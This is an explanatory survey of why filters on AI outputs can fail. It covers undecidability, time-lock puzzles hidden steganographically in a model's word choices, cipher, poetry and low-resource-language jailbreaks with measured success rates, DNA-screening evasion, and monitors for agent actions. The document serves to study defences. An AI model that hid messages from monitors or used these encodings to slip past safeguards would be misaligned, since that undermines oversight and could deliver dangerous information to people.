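Antivirus companies accept two kinds of mistake, and Evans describes their choice as one between annoying customers with false alarms and missing real viruses. Cohen suggested in the 1980s that users might tolerate both kinds to catch many viruses. Evans also points out that a program can avoid the impossibility result by watching what a script does and stopping it.

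### What a sound guard withholds

These methods block some harmless scripts to be certain of blocking the harmful ones, but blocking too much can also be unsafe. Amer and colleagues object that the withheld outputs could include a warning, a remedy or an argument that would expose a fault in the policy. If a guard blocks the best criticism of its rules, finding no criticism in the outputs it allows is poor evidence that the rules are good.

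The objection can be turned into a conditional proof. Suppose a safety guarantee required a guard to block every forbidden output and pass every permitted output that someone turned out to need. If any permitted output might be needed, the guard would have to pass them all. It would then be exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy and a full model.

Amer and colleagues concede that a weaker guarantee may be enough. Several outputs can often serve the same purpose, so a guard may only have to pass one of them. This is usually true of scripts. If the guard blocks a backup script because it contains a "while" loop, the model can write another that copies the same files with a counted loop, and the user loses nothing. Amer and colleagues also concede that counting the blocked outputs does not show that any of them are valuable.

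The exclusions matter more when no substitute is available in time. Suppose intruders are copying patient records from a hospital's network, and a technician asks a chatbot for a script to shut them out. The model writes one that would work, but the guard cannot verify it and blocks it. A verifiable version may exist, but if the model needs an hour to find it, the intruders can keep copying records in the meantime.

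## Does a limit on output length make exact checking possible?

A limit on output length makes an exact guard possible for every policy, because only finitely many outputs remain to classify. But the guard may be too large to store or too slow to run, and there may be no way to find it. All real models have an output limit, so these practical obstacles matter more to providers than the theorems about models that can write every finite string.

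### Every policy becomes a finite list

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its outputs are at most 1,000 tokens long. Each position can hold any token, so there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ outputs of full length. Including shorter outputs increases the total by only about 0.001%.

When output length is limited, any set of outputs is a regular language. An automaton can have one state for each possible beginning of an output, so its state at the end identifies the whole text. The designer then marks each complete text as permitted or forbidden. This works even for a ban on scripts that delete files, which is undecidable when scripts can have any length.

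Such an automaton has more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Some policies need far fewer states. The ban on "attack at dawn", for example, still needs only four. But most policies have no compact checker of any kind. If there are N outputs, there are 2^N policies, because each output can be permitted or forbidden. Fewer than 2^(N−10) programs are shorter than N − 10 bits, so fewer than one policy in a thousand has a program that short. Every other policy needs a program of at least N − 10 bits, which is nearly as long as a table with one bit for every output.

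As with the languages that have no definition, nobody is asking for filters for these policies.

### A guard that exists but that no general method can find

Amer and colleagues prove that a correct guard can exist for every length limit even when no algorithm can find those guards. Let B be an undecidable policy. For each limit n, some guard correctly classifies all outputs of up to n symbols, but no single algorithm can produce such a guard for every n. Such an algorithm would decide B, because we could classify any text by giving the algorithm the text's length and running the resulting guard on the text.

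We could build the guard for the ban on scripts that delete files if we knew how many scripts of up to 1,000 tokens do so. If that number were k, the guard could run every script of up to 1,000 tokens in isolation, one step of each at a time, until k of them had deleted something. It would then block those k scripts and pass the rest, which never delete anything.

The number k has at most 5,001 digits, so the guard would be a short program. But no algorithm can compute k for every length limit, because such an algorithm would give the general method that Amer and colleagues rule out. Even with k, the guard would have to wait for the slowest of the k scripts to finish, which could take unimaginably long.

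The proposition does not imply that any particular model lacks an exact guard, or that its guard needs a lot of computation. A provider needs a guard for only one length limit, and might devise one even though no general method exists. Still, 1,000 tokens are enough for scripts like the one about fifth powers, so an exact guard would settle every conjecture that such a search could refute.

### What the size of an automaton measures

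Sometimes a policy needs a very large automaton even though a short program can check it quickly. If w in the earlier example w#w has exactly n bits, there are only 2ⁿ such strings, so they form a regular language. But any automaton for that language needs at least 2ⁿ states.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem generalises the earlier argument about brackets. Two beginnings can share a state only if exactly the same continuations complete them. If u and v are different strings of n bits, the continuation #u completes u but not v, so each of the 2ⁿ strings needs its own state. For n = 128, that is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ states.

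A program can store the first 128 bits and compare them with the second 128 in well under a millisecond. As with the rule about any 16 consecutive digits, it doesn't have to list the states.

Small changes to the machine or the text also remove the difficulty. If a finite automaton can move back and forth over the text, it needs fewer than 1,000 states for n = 128. It stores one bit, moves 129 places right to compare it with the bit there, then moves 128 places back to reach the next bit. If the text instead interleaves the two copies bit by bit, so that 011 becomes 001111, an ordinary automaton can check with four states that every bit appears twice, however long w is.

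The number of states therefore depends on the kind of machine as well as on the task. Another kind of program may easily detect a harm that requires a huge automaton, so the automaton's size is not evidence that the harm is hard to detect. The fact that a bounded policy is regular also doesn't mean much, because even a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory is a finite automaton, with 2^128,000,000,000 states, one for each possible content of its memory.

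### Guards that are right on average

A provider may not care about most of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ outputs, since its model will almost never produce them. Amer and colleagues prove that for every policy, every probability distribution over outputs and every tolerance δ above zero, some sound guard blocks a permitted output with probability less than δ.

This guard uses a list of outputs, taken from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to more than 1 − δ. The list is finite even if the model has no length limit. The guard passes the permitted outputs on the list and blocks everything else. Its only mistakes are blocking permitted outputs that are not on the list, which have total probability less than δ.

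If δ is one in a million, ordinary users would hardly notice the guard. But building it requires knowing which outputs on the list are permitted. If the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can turn every finite list into such a guard, because given a list of one output, it would have to determine whether that output is permitted, and so it would decide the policy.

The list can also be far too long. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 1,000 positions. It then has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, equally likely outputs, and the list has to include nearly all of them.

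A guard with a low average error can also fail completely for a small group. If answers about a rare disease make up less than one output in a million, the guard could block all of them and still meet the tolerance.

### When an attacker chooses the output

A guard's average error rate poorly predicts how often it will fail when someone searches for its mistakes. The guard might miss only one forbidden output in a million in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds a prompt that leads to a miss can reuse that prompt and share it.

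Amer and colleagues give a lower limit of a × s × L on the expected loss per use, whatever the average error is. Here a is the share of uses that come from attackers, s is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and L is the smallest loss that such an output causes. As an invented example, if one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in five succeeds, and each success costs at least £5 million, the expected loss is at least £10 per use. A provider would have to estimate its own figures.

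With a sound guard, s is zero and attackers gain nothing. The guard built from a list of likely outputs has this advantage, but a provider may be unable to build it. Providers usually have a guard with a measured error rate instead. Even if testers fail to get anything past that guard, it may still be unsound, because the next attacker may try something the testers did not.

NIST, the US standards agency, has announced a proof that a fixed set of guardrails cannot be robust against all adversarial prompts when attackers adapt. The agency recommends continuous monitoring and updating instead of a "one and done" approach to security.

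### Puzzles that are quick to make and slow to open

A policy can have a short, exact checking program that is too slow to use. Cryptography offers a way to construct such cases, under assumptions that most cryptographers accept. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the following design in 1996:

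1. The maker chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get n.
2. The maker picks a random number r and a number of steps t.
3. The solution is the number that results from squaring r t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. In symbols, it is r^(2^t) mod n.
4. The maker encrypts the message with the solution as the key, then publishes n, r, t and the encrypted message, but not p and q.

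A solver has to do all t squarings. The maker can instead divide the exponent 2^t by (p − 1)(q − 1) and use the remainder as the exponent. Take p = 7 and q = 11, so that n = 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, and let r = 2 and t = 10. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker computes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets the same answer from 2⁴ = 16. With primes this small, the solver would soon notice the repeating pattern, but this does not help when the primes are hundreds of digits long. Even if t is a trillion, the maker needs only a few thousand multiplications.

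Extra processors do not help the solver much, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Decades of experience suggest that a solver without p and q has no faster method, but nobody has proved it. A large quantum computer could break this design by finding p and q. Ball and colleagues mention newer puzzles, based on a different problem, that may resist quantum computers. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) points out that most software puzzles fix the number of steps rather than the time, so faster hardware opens them sooner.

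### Hiding a puzzle in ordinary text

A filter might flag a long string of random-looking digits, so Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle in normal writing. Their constructed model chooses its tokens using the puzzle's bits in place of the usual random numbers. If "big" and "large" are equally likely as the next token, the model writes "big" when the next bit is 0 and "large" when it is 1. Anyone who can compute the original model's probabilities can recover the bits from the text.

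Unequal probabilities make recovery harder. If one token has a probability of ¼ and the other ¾, two random bits can decide between them, but three of the four possible pairs lead to the likelier token, so a reader who sees that token cannot tell which pair produced it. The method carries this missing information into the next choice, so the reader can recover it from later tokens.

The model scrambles the puzzle before hiding it, so the puzzle looks random to anyone without time to solve it, and the text looks like the original model's ordinary output. Unlike earlier schemes in which the model and the user share a secret key, this one lets any reader who does the computation recover the message.

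### The theorem about output filters

Ball and colleagues prove one theorem about filters on prompts and another about filters on outputs. In the first, an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but a much faster filter does not. In the second, the model hides a harmful output in a puzzle that the reader solves.

The output theorem starts with any model M whose outputs are random enough to hold a puzzle, and any harm measure H, a function that gives each output a score, with 0 for harmless. If the puzzles are secure, there are a second model M′, about as fast as M, and a second harm measure H′ such that:

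- For every message in a chosen set of harmful messages, M′ can write an output that hides it. H′ almost always scores this output at least in proportion to the average harm, under H, of M's open response to the message.
- H and H′ give the same score to almost all of M's ordinary outputs.
- No filter that runs for at most 2^(ελ) steps can distinguish the outputs with hidden messages from M's ordinary outputs noticeably better than by guessing. Here λ sets the difficulty of the puzzle, and ε is a constant between 0 and 1.

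*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem with a harm measure that returns only yes or no.

A filter with more computing time than the model still fails because the model doesn't have to open the puzzle. Making the puzzle with the shortcut takes little computation, while opening it takes 2^λ squarings. For λ = 100, that is about 10³⁰ squarings, or 40 trillion years at a billion per second, so giving the filter a thousand times the model's computing time makes no practical difference. A filter with unlimited time could open every puzzle and be exact, so the failure is not due to undecidability.

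H′ can identify the harm because it solves the puzzle. Ball and colleagues interpret H′ as the world's eventual verdict on an output, so it may take far longer to run than the model or the filter. A real reader cannot wait 40 trillion years for the solution, and a message that nobody can read does no harm. They therefore note that the puzzle can be easier, but the theorem then covers only faster filters.

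If a puzzle takes a week to solve, a patient user can read the message after a week, but a provider that checked for such puzzles by solving them would have to delay every reply by a week. The formal guarantee is weaker than this example suggests, because for a puzzle of t steps it covers only filters that run for fewer than about t^ε steps. If ε were ½, a puzzle of a trillion steps would be guaranteed to resist only filters that run for fewer than about a million steps.

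### Can judgement be separated from intelligence?

Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned AI system's "intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". They mean that a provider cannot make an untrusted model safe by adding a filter that sees only its prompts and outputs. They apply this to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in which one AI system designs experiments and a more powerful one assesses whether they are safe. The output theorem implies that even the more powerful system could miss a danger. Ball and colleagues add that if the first system is trustworthy by design, as Bengio and colleagues intend, it is unclear why a second system needs to check it. One answer is that an honest system can still make mistakes, which a second system may catch.

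The theorems do not apply to every existing chatbot, though they are commonly misread that way. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, that the prompt theorem is about a specially constructed model, not a fixed model that a company has trained honestly. The output theorem has the same limitation, since M′ is built to hide messages and H′ is built to count them as harm. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the results less carefully, reporting that they should hold for any filter-based system.

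Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, may be unable to inspect a model, so its filter would have to work for every possible model. One counterexample rules that out. They also argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite a seemingly artificial flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain, which attackers used to steal over $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason to take the construction seriously, but it doesn't show how often real models would behave like M′.

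The theorem also doesn't cover many harms. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, as with a printed card number. An insult or a false accusation hurts people when they read it in plain words, so hiding it in a puzzle would mostly prevent the harm. The construction suits information that someone wants badly enough to spend a week computing, such as instructions for a weapon.

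Even there, the filter fails because it has neither the primes p and q nor enough time to find them. It may correctly classify weapon instructions as dangerous, and given p and q, it could find the instructions at once. A filter with better judgement but the same resources would also fail.

The version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, has a more modest title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), and its abstract and conclusions omit the claim about intelligence and judgement. The conference website still lists it as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. The new conclusion is that output filters fail if they have less computing power than the "downstream environment" (whoever or whatever uses the output). This fits the proof better, because the proof relies on the filter having less computing power than the user of the output.

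The published version still overstates some points. It concludes that the only way to judge an output's harm is to "execute it in the world", but an output containing a card number can be judged without doing so. It also recommends devoting at least as many resources to safety as to capability. The prompt theorem partly supports this, but under the output theorem a filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model.

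A provider that controls how its model runs has other defences, such as examining the token probabilities. In ordinary decoding, a program outside the model uses random numbers to select each token. To hide a puzzle in its output, a model would therefore have to give almost all the probability to tokens fixed in advance, which an examination of the probabilities could reveal. This supports the published version's recommendation that auditors should have access to a model's internals.

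Rewriting each reply with a trusted model could also destroy the puzzle, which depends on the exact choice of tokens. Ball and colleagues prove that filters that edit prompts can fail, but their proof covers only edits that some watermark (a hidden mark in a model's text) would survive. They note that no known watermark survives every edit.

A length limit can also help, because a secure puzzle takes many bits to write out. If n has 2,048 bits, a common size in cryptography, then n and r together need about 4,000 bits. A model whose text carries one random bit per token could not fit them into 1,000 tokens. It could still spread the puzzle over several replies, so the limit would have to apply to all the output that one user can collect.

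## What do encodings and paraphrases show about text and meaning?

Encodings and paraphrases show that the symbols in a text do not determine what a reader can learn from it. The same dangerous instructions can appear in plain English, in cipher or in a little-used language, with no words in common. A policy defined as a fixed set of strings does not account for what the reader can decode.

### A proof that a filter must permit everything or nothing

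Glukhov and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about output filters. Unlike Rice's theorem, it still holds when outputs have a length limit. It makes two assumptions:

- The model can apply any invertible transformation to its output when a user asks. A transformation is invertible if it never turns two different texts into the same one, so that someone who knows the rule can recover the original. One example is moving each letter three places along the alphabet, which turns "hello" into "khoor".
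- If a text is forbidden, so is every transformed version that the recipient can reverse. A recipe for a nerve agent is still forbidden in cipher if the recipient can decipher it.

Under these assumptions, a filter with no information about what its recipients can decode must either permit every text up to the length limit or block them all.

To prove this, suppose the filter permits "hello" and forbids the recipe. Let g be the transformation that swaps these two texts and leaves all others unchanged. It is invertible, because applying it twice restores the original. By the first assumption, a user can ask for the recipe transformed by g, and the model will reply "hello". By the second, "hello" is forbidden if the recipient can reverse g, and the filter cannot rule that out. So "hello" must be both permitted and forbidden, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any pair of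 permitted and forbidden texts, so a filter that forbids one text must forbid them all.

A policy that permits no text is unworkable, because the filter in this model replaces each forbidden output with a permitted one, such as "I am unable to answer". If no text is permitted, the filter cannot send even a refusal.

### What the recipient already knows

The swap in the proof is an unusual code. To reverse it, the recipient needs a table that matches "hello" to the recipe, so they must already have the recipe and learn nothing from the model's reply. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers rarely know in advance what the model will write, so they would need a code that works for any text.

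If the recipient fixes the code before the model answers, the length of the reply limits how much they can learn from it. A five-letter reply, for example, can distinguish between at most 26⁵, or about 12 million, messages. A short reply can still be harmful if the recipient already has most of the information. A chemist with 1,000 candidate recipes needs only a three-digit number to learn which one works. Someone who starts with only a general code, such as a letter shift, needs a reply long enough to carry all the missing information.

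The theorem therefore gives good reason to worry about long replies, though little reason to ban "hello". A one-time pad is a code that combines each character of a message with one character of a random key of the same length. For any encoded text, some key decodes it into any given message of that length. Without the key, no amount of computation can show whether the text contains instructions for making a nerve agent or a cake. The user can choose the key at random before asking, so the key doesn't contain the instructions either.

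Glukhov and colleagues also describe how a user and a model could agree on a key while the filter reads every message. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, each side picks a secret number and sends only a value computed from it. Each side then combines its own secret with the other's value to get the same key, which an observer would need far too much computation to find. The provider, however, runs the model and may be able to read the model's secret number.

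The assumption that a model can apply any transformation is not literally true. Most transformations, like most policies on outputs of limited length, have no description much shorter than a complete table, so no user could explain them to a model. In 2023 models also made mistakes with simple codes, although Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that a model with a code interpreter could avoid them.

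Newer models are much better at working in cipher. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested Claude models with 28 jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Nineteen of them put both the question and the answer into cipher. The test used multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. Averaged over all 28 methods, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, whereas Opus 4.6, given as much time to reason as it could use, lost 7.7%. The gap arises partly because larger models can read ciphers that smaller ones cannot. Even the better models still lost about a third of their accuracy with the most complex ciphers, so the assumption fits simple codes better than elaborate ones.

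### The same text for different recipients

For each recipient r, let H(r) be the set of texts that would be harmful to give to r. If a recipe is harmful, H(r) contains the plain English version for a recipient who knows no codes, and also the enciphered version for one who has the key. Each H(r) is an ordinary formal language. A filter that has no information about the recipient can be sound only if it blocks every text that belongs to H(r) for at least one possible recipient. The proof shows that such a filter must block all texts if the possible recipients include holders of every conceivable decoding table.

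The filter's task is much easier when there are fewer possible recipients. If they know only English and the 25 letter shifts, the filter can undo each shift and check the results. The difficulty therefore comes from not knowing what the recipient can decode, and whether a text is harmful depends on who receives it. This is also true of ordinary language. "It's the second one" is useless to most people, but a burglar with two possible addresses could learn from it which is right.

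Amer and colleagues avoid the theorem by fixing the policy as a set of strings. If that set contains the recipe in English but not in cipher, a guard can pass the cipher version and still count as exact. They note that their result is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem's policy depends on what the recipient can decode and theirs does not. As the previous section explained, an exact guard exists for every fixed policy on outputs of limited length, but such a policy may leave out texts that would harm someone.

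*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a follow-up to the work on filters, recommends that providers assess whether a model's replies help someone infer dangerous information, rather than whether the replies themselves are dangerous. This would catch the three-digit number for the chemist if the filter had information about the 1,000 recipes. The paper concedes that proper defences of this kind will make models less useful to harmless users.

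### How often disguised requests succeed

Most experiments with encodings and paraphrases disguise the user's request, not the model's answer. They measure how often a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests still refuses when the form of those requests changes. The results show how much refusals depend on wording, but they do not test the theorem directly.

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) summarise Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's 2023 explanation of jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks give the model a task that conflicts with its safety rules. Others exploit "mismatched generalisation", in which the model can understand a request that differs in form from the examples it was trained to refuse. Ciphers, little-used languages and unusual styles work this way.

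Bisconti and colleagues had a language model rewrite each of 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark as a poem, then gave both versions once to each of 25 models. Three of those models judged all the answers by majority vote, and people checked a sample. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 8% of the prose requests and 43% of the poems. For 20 poems that the researchers wrote by hand, the average was 62%, and individual models ranged from no unsafe answers for GPT-5 nano to 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

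The averages cover large differences between companies. With the automatic poems, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models but only from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose. Small models often refused more than larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they did not understand the metaphors. A disguised request works only if the model can understand it, so the ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not read did not work.

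These figures may overstate the danger. The judges counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so some answers they marked unsafe may have contained nothing an attacker could use.

Many of the same researchers tried other styles on newer models. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests in five literary and scholarly styles and tested 31 models. Direct requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and restyled ones about 55%. Restyled requests succeeded about 17% of the time on Anthropic's models, 42% on OpenAI's and over 65% on several other companies'. The rewritten prompts also asked for an interpretation or a translation of the disguised text, so the added task may explain part of the rise.

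Plain rewording still works on the best recent models, but less often. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated search for successful prompts and counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The search succeeded on 10.1% of the prompts that Opus 4.8 answered, 9.7% of those that Fable 5 answered and 12.1% of those that Fable 5.1 answered. Opus 4.8 responded to 91% of attempts and Fable 5 to only 56%, so the success rates across all attempts are about 9% for Opus 4.8 and 5% for Fable 5.

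### Is English the safest language?

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that the language in which a model is least safe depends on the model, although researchers had long expected models to be less safe in languages with little training text. The study tested models from five companies at several randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration received 315 harmful requests in ten languages, ten times each, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 configurations, including all 16 of xAI's Grok models, were least safe in English. Grok's configurations gave unsafe answers to 22% of the English requests and 12% of the Bengali ones. Only about 2% of Grok's responses showed a failure to understand the request, so such failures explain little of this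 difference.

A success rate alone does not show why a request succeeded. The Stanford team therefore treated each response like an exam answer. In their statistical model, the chance of a safe response rises with the tested model's general safety and falls with the difficulty of the request, the difficulty of the language, and any extra difficulty of that request in that language. Some of the largest extra difficulties came from bad translations, which gave the models a different request from the one intended. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in extra difficulty.

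*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked for the internal activity that accompanies a model's refusals in English. For harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, less than 10% of this activity remained in most combinations of model and language. Literal translations and versions adapted to local culture produced nearly identical internal patterns, which the paper takes as a sign that the models represent the meaning but do not connect it to refusal. That is plausible, but a model that understood neither version could also produce similar patterns for both.

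### Proteins that keep their shape but not their sequence

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. Their screening software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches for review (*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*).

A gene encodes a protein, a chain of amino acids, using three DNA letters for each amino acid. There are 64 groups of three letters but only 20 amino acids, so an amino acid has about three spellings on average. A protein of 100 amino acids has around 3¹⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible spellings in DNA. Screening software can handle all of them by translating the DNA into amino acids before comparing it, because nearly all living things use the same translation table.

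In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI design software to make changes that translation cannot undo. They changed a protein's amino acids while preserving its predicted shape, and so potentially its function. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* calls the results "paraphrased" proteins. The team generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

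The software performed badly on these variants before it was updated. In a first trial with one toxin, nearly all the redesigned sequences passed the screening at four DNA companies, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* gives 97% as the share flagged after the update.

The tools did well at ordinary matching. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool in a standard test detected more than 95% of the sequences of concern. But a redesigned protein could keep its predicted function without resembling anything in the database closely enough to be detected.

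The study was a computer simulation, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have worked. A variant that no longer functions is harmless, so it is not an error for a tool to let it through. The updates therefore targeted the variants most likely to have kept their function.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports a later test on fragments of redesigned proteins. Two of four updated tools reliably detected even short fragments, and further upgrades improved the other two. The paper still calls for new kinds of screening. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that comparing sequences flags harmless genes from regulated organisms and misses hazardous genes that resemble nothing on the list. Screening by function would address both mistakes, but it requires predicting what an unfamiliar protein does.

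This case separates the difficulty of decoding a sequence from the difficulty of predicting its effect, which are easy to confuse in text. Cells do not have secret codes, so the screening software can determine exactly how they will translate the DNA. It still missed variants because a protein's effect is hard to predict from its sequence. How a person will use the protein is a separate question, so companies also check who is ordering and for what purpose.

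### Decoding text before checking it

A filter can normalise a text, which means undoing an encoding before checking it. This can be exact if the list of codes is fixed and the original policy is decidable, because the filter can decode the text in every way on the list and apply the policy to each result. Glukhov and colleagues give the example "doodqlpdovduhhtxdo", which a filter can decode as "all animals are equal" by trying the 25 letter shifts.

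Each extra code also creates new false alarms. A filter that bans "jolly" under every letter shift has to block "cheer", because moving each letter of "cheer" forward seven places in the alphabet gives "jolly". If users can apply several codes in a row, the number of combinations grows quickly, and 20 codes allow 8,000 sequences of three.

Recent systems therefore ask a language model to work out what a text says. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on requests in five text encodings and six kinds of image. Their program copied any text in an image, restated the request in plain language and passed the restatement to a filter. They tried five filters, protecting two small open models.

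Copying out the text made a large difference for filters that could not read images. It also made some filters block many harmless images, as the table shows for one of the two models.

| Filter | Extra harmful images blocked (percentage points) | Extra harmless images blocked (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84 | 69 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 70 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 70 | 9 |
| ThinkGuard | 69 | 26 |
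| GuardReasoner-VL, which already reads images | 17 | 28 |

The harmless requests came from a test set designed to look suspicious, so ordinary users would meet fewer false alarms.

Restating the request often removed useful evidence. The restatement kept only 40% of the important words in the original request, compared with about 80% for the copied text. Most filters also did badly on requests disguised as computer code, and restating these did not help.

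An attacker can try every encoding and needs only one to work. With the best filter alone, at least one of the eleven encodings succeeded for 66% of the harmful requests to one model and 82% to the other. With restatement added, the best results were 68% and 70%. The average success rate for a single encoding was about a quarter as high, so reporting averages can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

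Checking both the copied or original text and the restatement reduced the attacker's success rate to between 43% and 69%. But for most filters, the whole system then refused 83% to 91% of harmless requests. No combination in the main comparison kept the attacker's success rate at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless requests.

### Blocking what cannot be read

A filter can block text that it cannot decode. This stops messages enciphered with a one-time pad, because they look like random characters. It can also work against simpler ciphers. When Zhu and colleagues tried their jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology questions, Anthropic's filter stopped nearly all attempts for most methods. Some complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time, but with the loss of accuracy already mentioned.

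Plenty of harmless text looks unreadable to a filter, including compressed data, chess notation and DNA sequences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that LlamaGuard-3, one of the filters they tested, flagged 10% of harmless requests in plain language but 61% of the same kind of requests written as code.

Speakers of less common languages can bear much of this burden. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a multilingual filter that misses few harmful requests in any group of languages. But its smaller version wrongly flags 68.5% of safe prompts in Indian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The larger version still wrongly flags 60.7% and 52.6%. A filter can avoid missing harmful requests in an unfamiliar language by flagging most prompts in that language, including safe ones.

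Blocking unreadable text also doesn't stop paraphrases, since a poem or a bureaucratic memo is readable. It doesn't stop the puzzles of Ball and colleagues either, because they are hidden in the choice of words in ordinary prose.

### Allowing only approved outputs

A provider can list what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues propose templates for an email assistant, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date] at [time] for [topic]". The model only chooses a template, and people can check every template in advance. A finite list of templates is a regular language, so an automaton can enforce it exactly. A recipe in cipher is extremely unlikely to match an approved sentence by accident.

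A blank for a date is easy to restrict to a fixed format. A blank for a topic is harder to restrict, and if it can hold any text, it can contain the recipe. Glukhov and colleagues therefore store the contents of the blanks outside the model and pass them on under other controls.

A short list of templates also allows the slow leak described earlier for a filter that permits only "yes" and "no". Choosing one of 1,000 templates conveys about ten binary digits instead of one, so the leak is about ten times as fast. A provider can prevent this by also restricting prompts to approved templates and fixing the reply to each. Glukhov and colleagues note that a lookup table could then replace the model. The table could answer questions about a bank's opening hours, but it could do very little of what people use language models for.

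### Reading the prompt and the reply together

A user who wants an encoded reply usually has to explain the encoding to the model. A filter that reads both the prompt and the reply then has the explanation too. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about output filters does not apply to such a filter.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks on an earlier Anthropic system that checked prompts and replies separately. Attackers had the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, or answer in riddles, so the replies looked innocent when checked without the prompt. Anthropic then tried a filter that reads the whole exchange while the model is writing.

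Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier system in 695,000 attempts, and two in the new system in 226,000. The rate fell by about half, but this could be chance, since the earlier rate would have produced only about four weaknesses in the second test. Only one attack on the new system worked for all the test questions, and it took 100 hours to find. Four such attacks on the earlier system took an average of 27 hours each.

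Reading each exchange as a whole increased the computation needed to run the safeguards by about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues later cut the system's computation by a factor of 40 by running a very light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on suspicious exchanges. That version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and in over 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found an attack that extracted detailed answers to all the test questions.

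Automated attacks did better. Zhu and colleagues ran one that searches for text to put in front of a question and leaves the question unchanged. It got past Anthropic's filter, which read the prompt and the reply together, in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The filter therefore failed even when the harmful question was in plain language.

A filter that reads only one exchange also has no access to a code that the user and the model share from elsewhere. If the user explained the code in an earlier conversation, the provider can address this by keeping records. Glukhov and colleagues suggest a harder case, in which an attacker plants a secret key on web pages that later become training data. If the model memorises the key, the user only has to mention it, and neither the prompt nor the reply contains the information needed to decode the answer.

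## Are an agent's actions easier to check than its words?

An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, such as functions that search a database, send an email or move money. An agent's actions are easier to check than its words when the action itself is harmful, such as a refund to the wrong account, but not when the harm is in the text the action delivers, such as a threatening email.

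A tool call is a short text in a fixed format. A shop's customer service agent might write `{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order": "W1042", "amount": 50}}`. The shop's programmers decide in advance which tools exist and what type of value each argument takes, so `amount` has to be a number. A customer can ask for money back in many ways, but the agent has to call `refund` to pay it. A program can therefore check a rule against refunds above £40 just by comparing `amount` with 40.

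A call also has no effect until the software around the model executes it. A monitor can hold the call while checking it, and the customer notices only a short delay.

These advantages shrink as tools become more general. An agent with command-line access can delete a file with many different commands, or write a script that does it, so a list of forbidden commands can miss equivalent ones, just as a list of forbidden phrases can miss paraphrases.

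### Exact monitors for named actions

Amer and colleagues prove a theorem about monitors that matches their theorem about guards, with much the same proof. A monitor here stops a program just before an action that would break a policy. If the policy is a safety property in the formal sense, an exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which finite traces the policy forbids.

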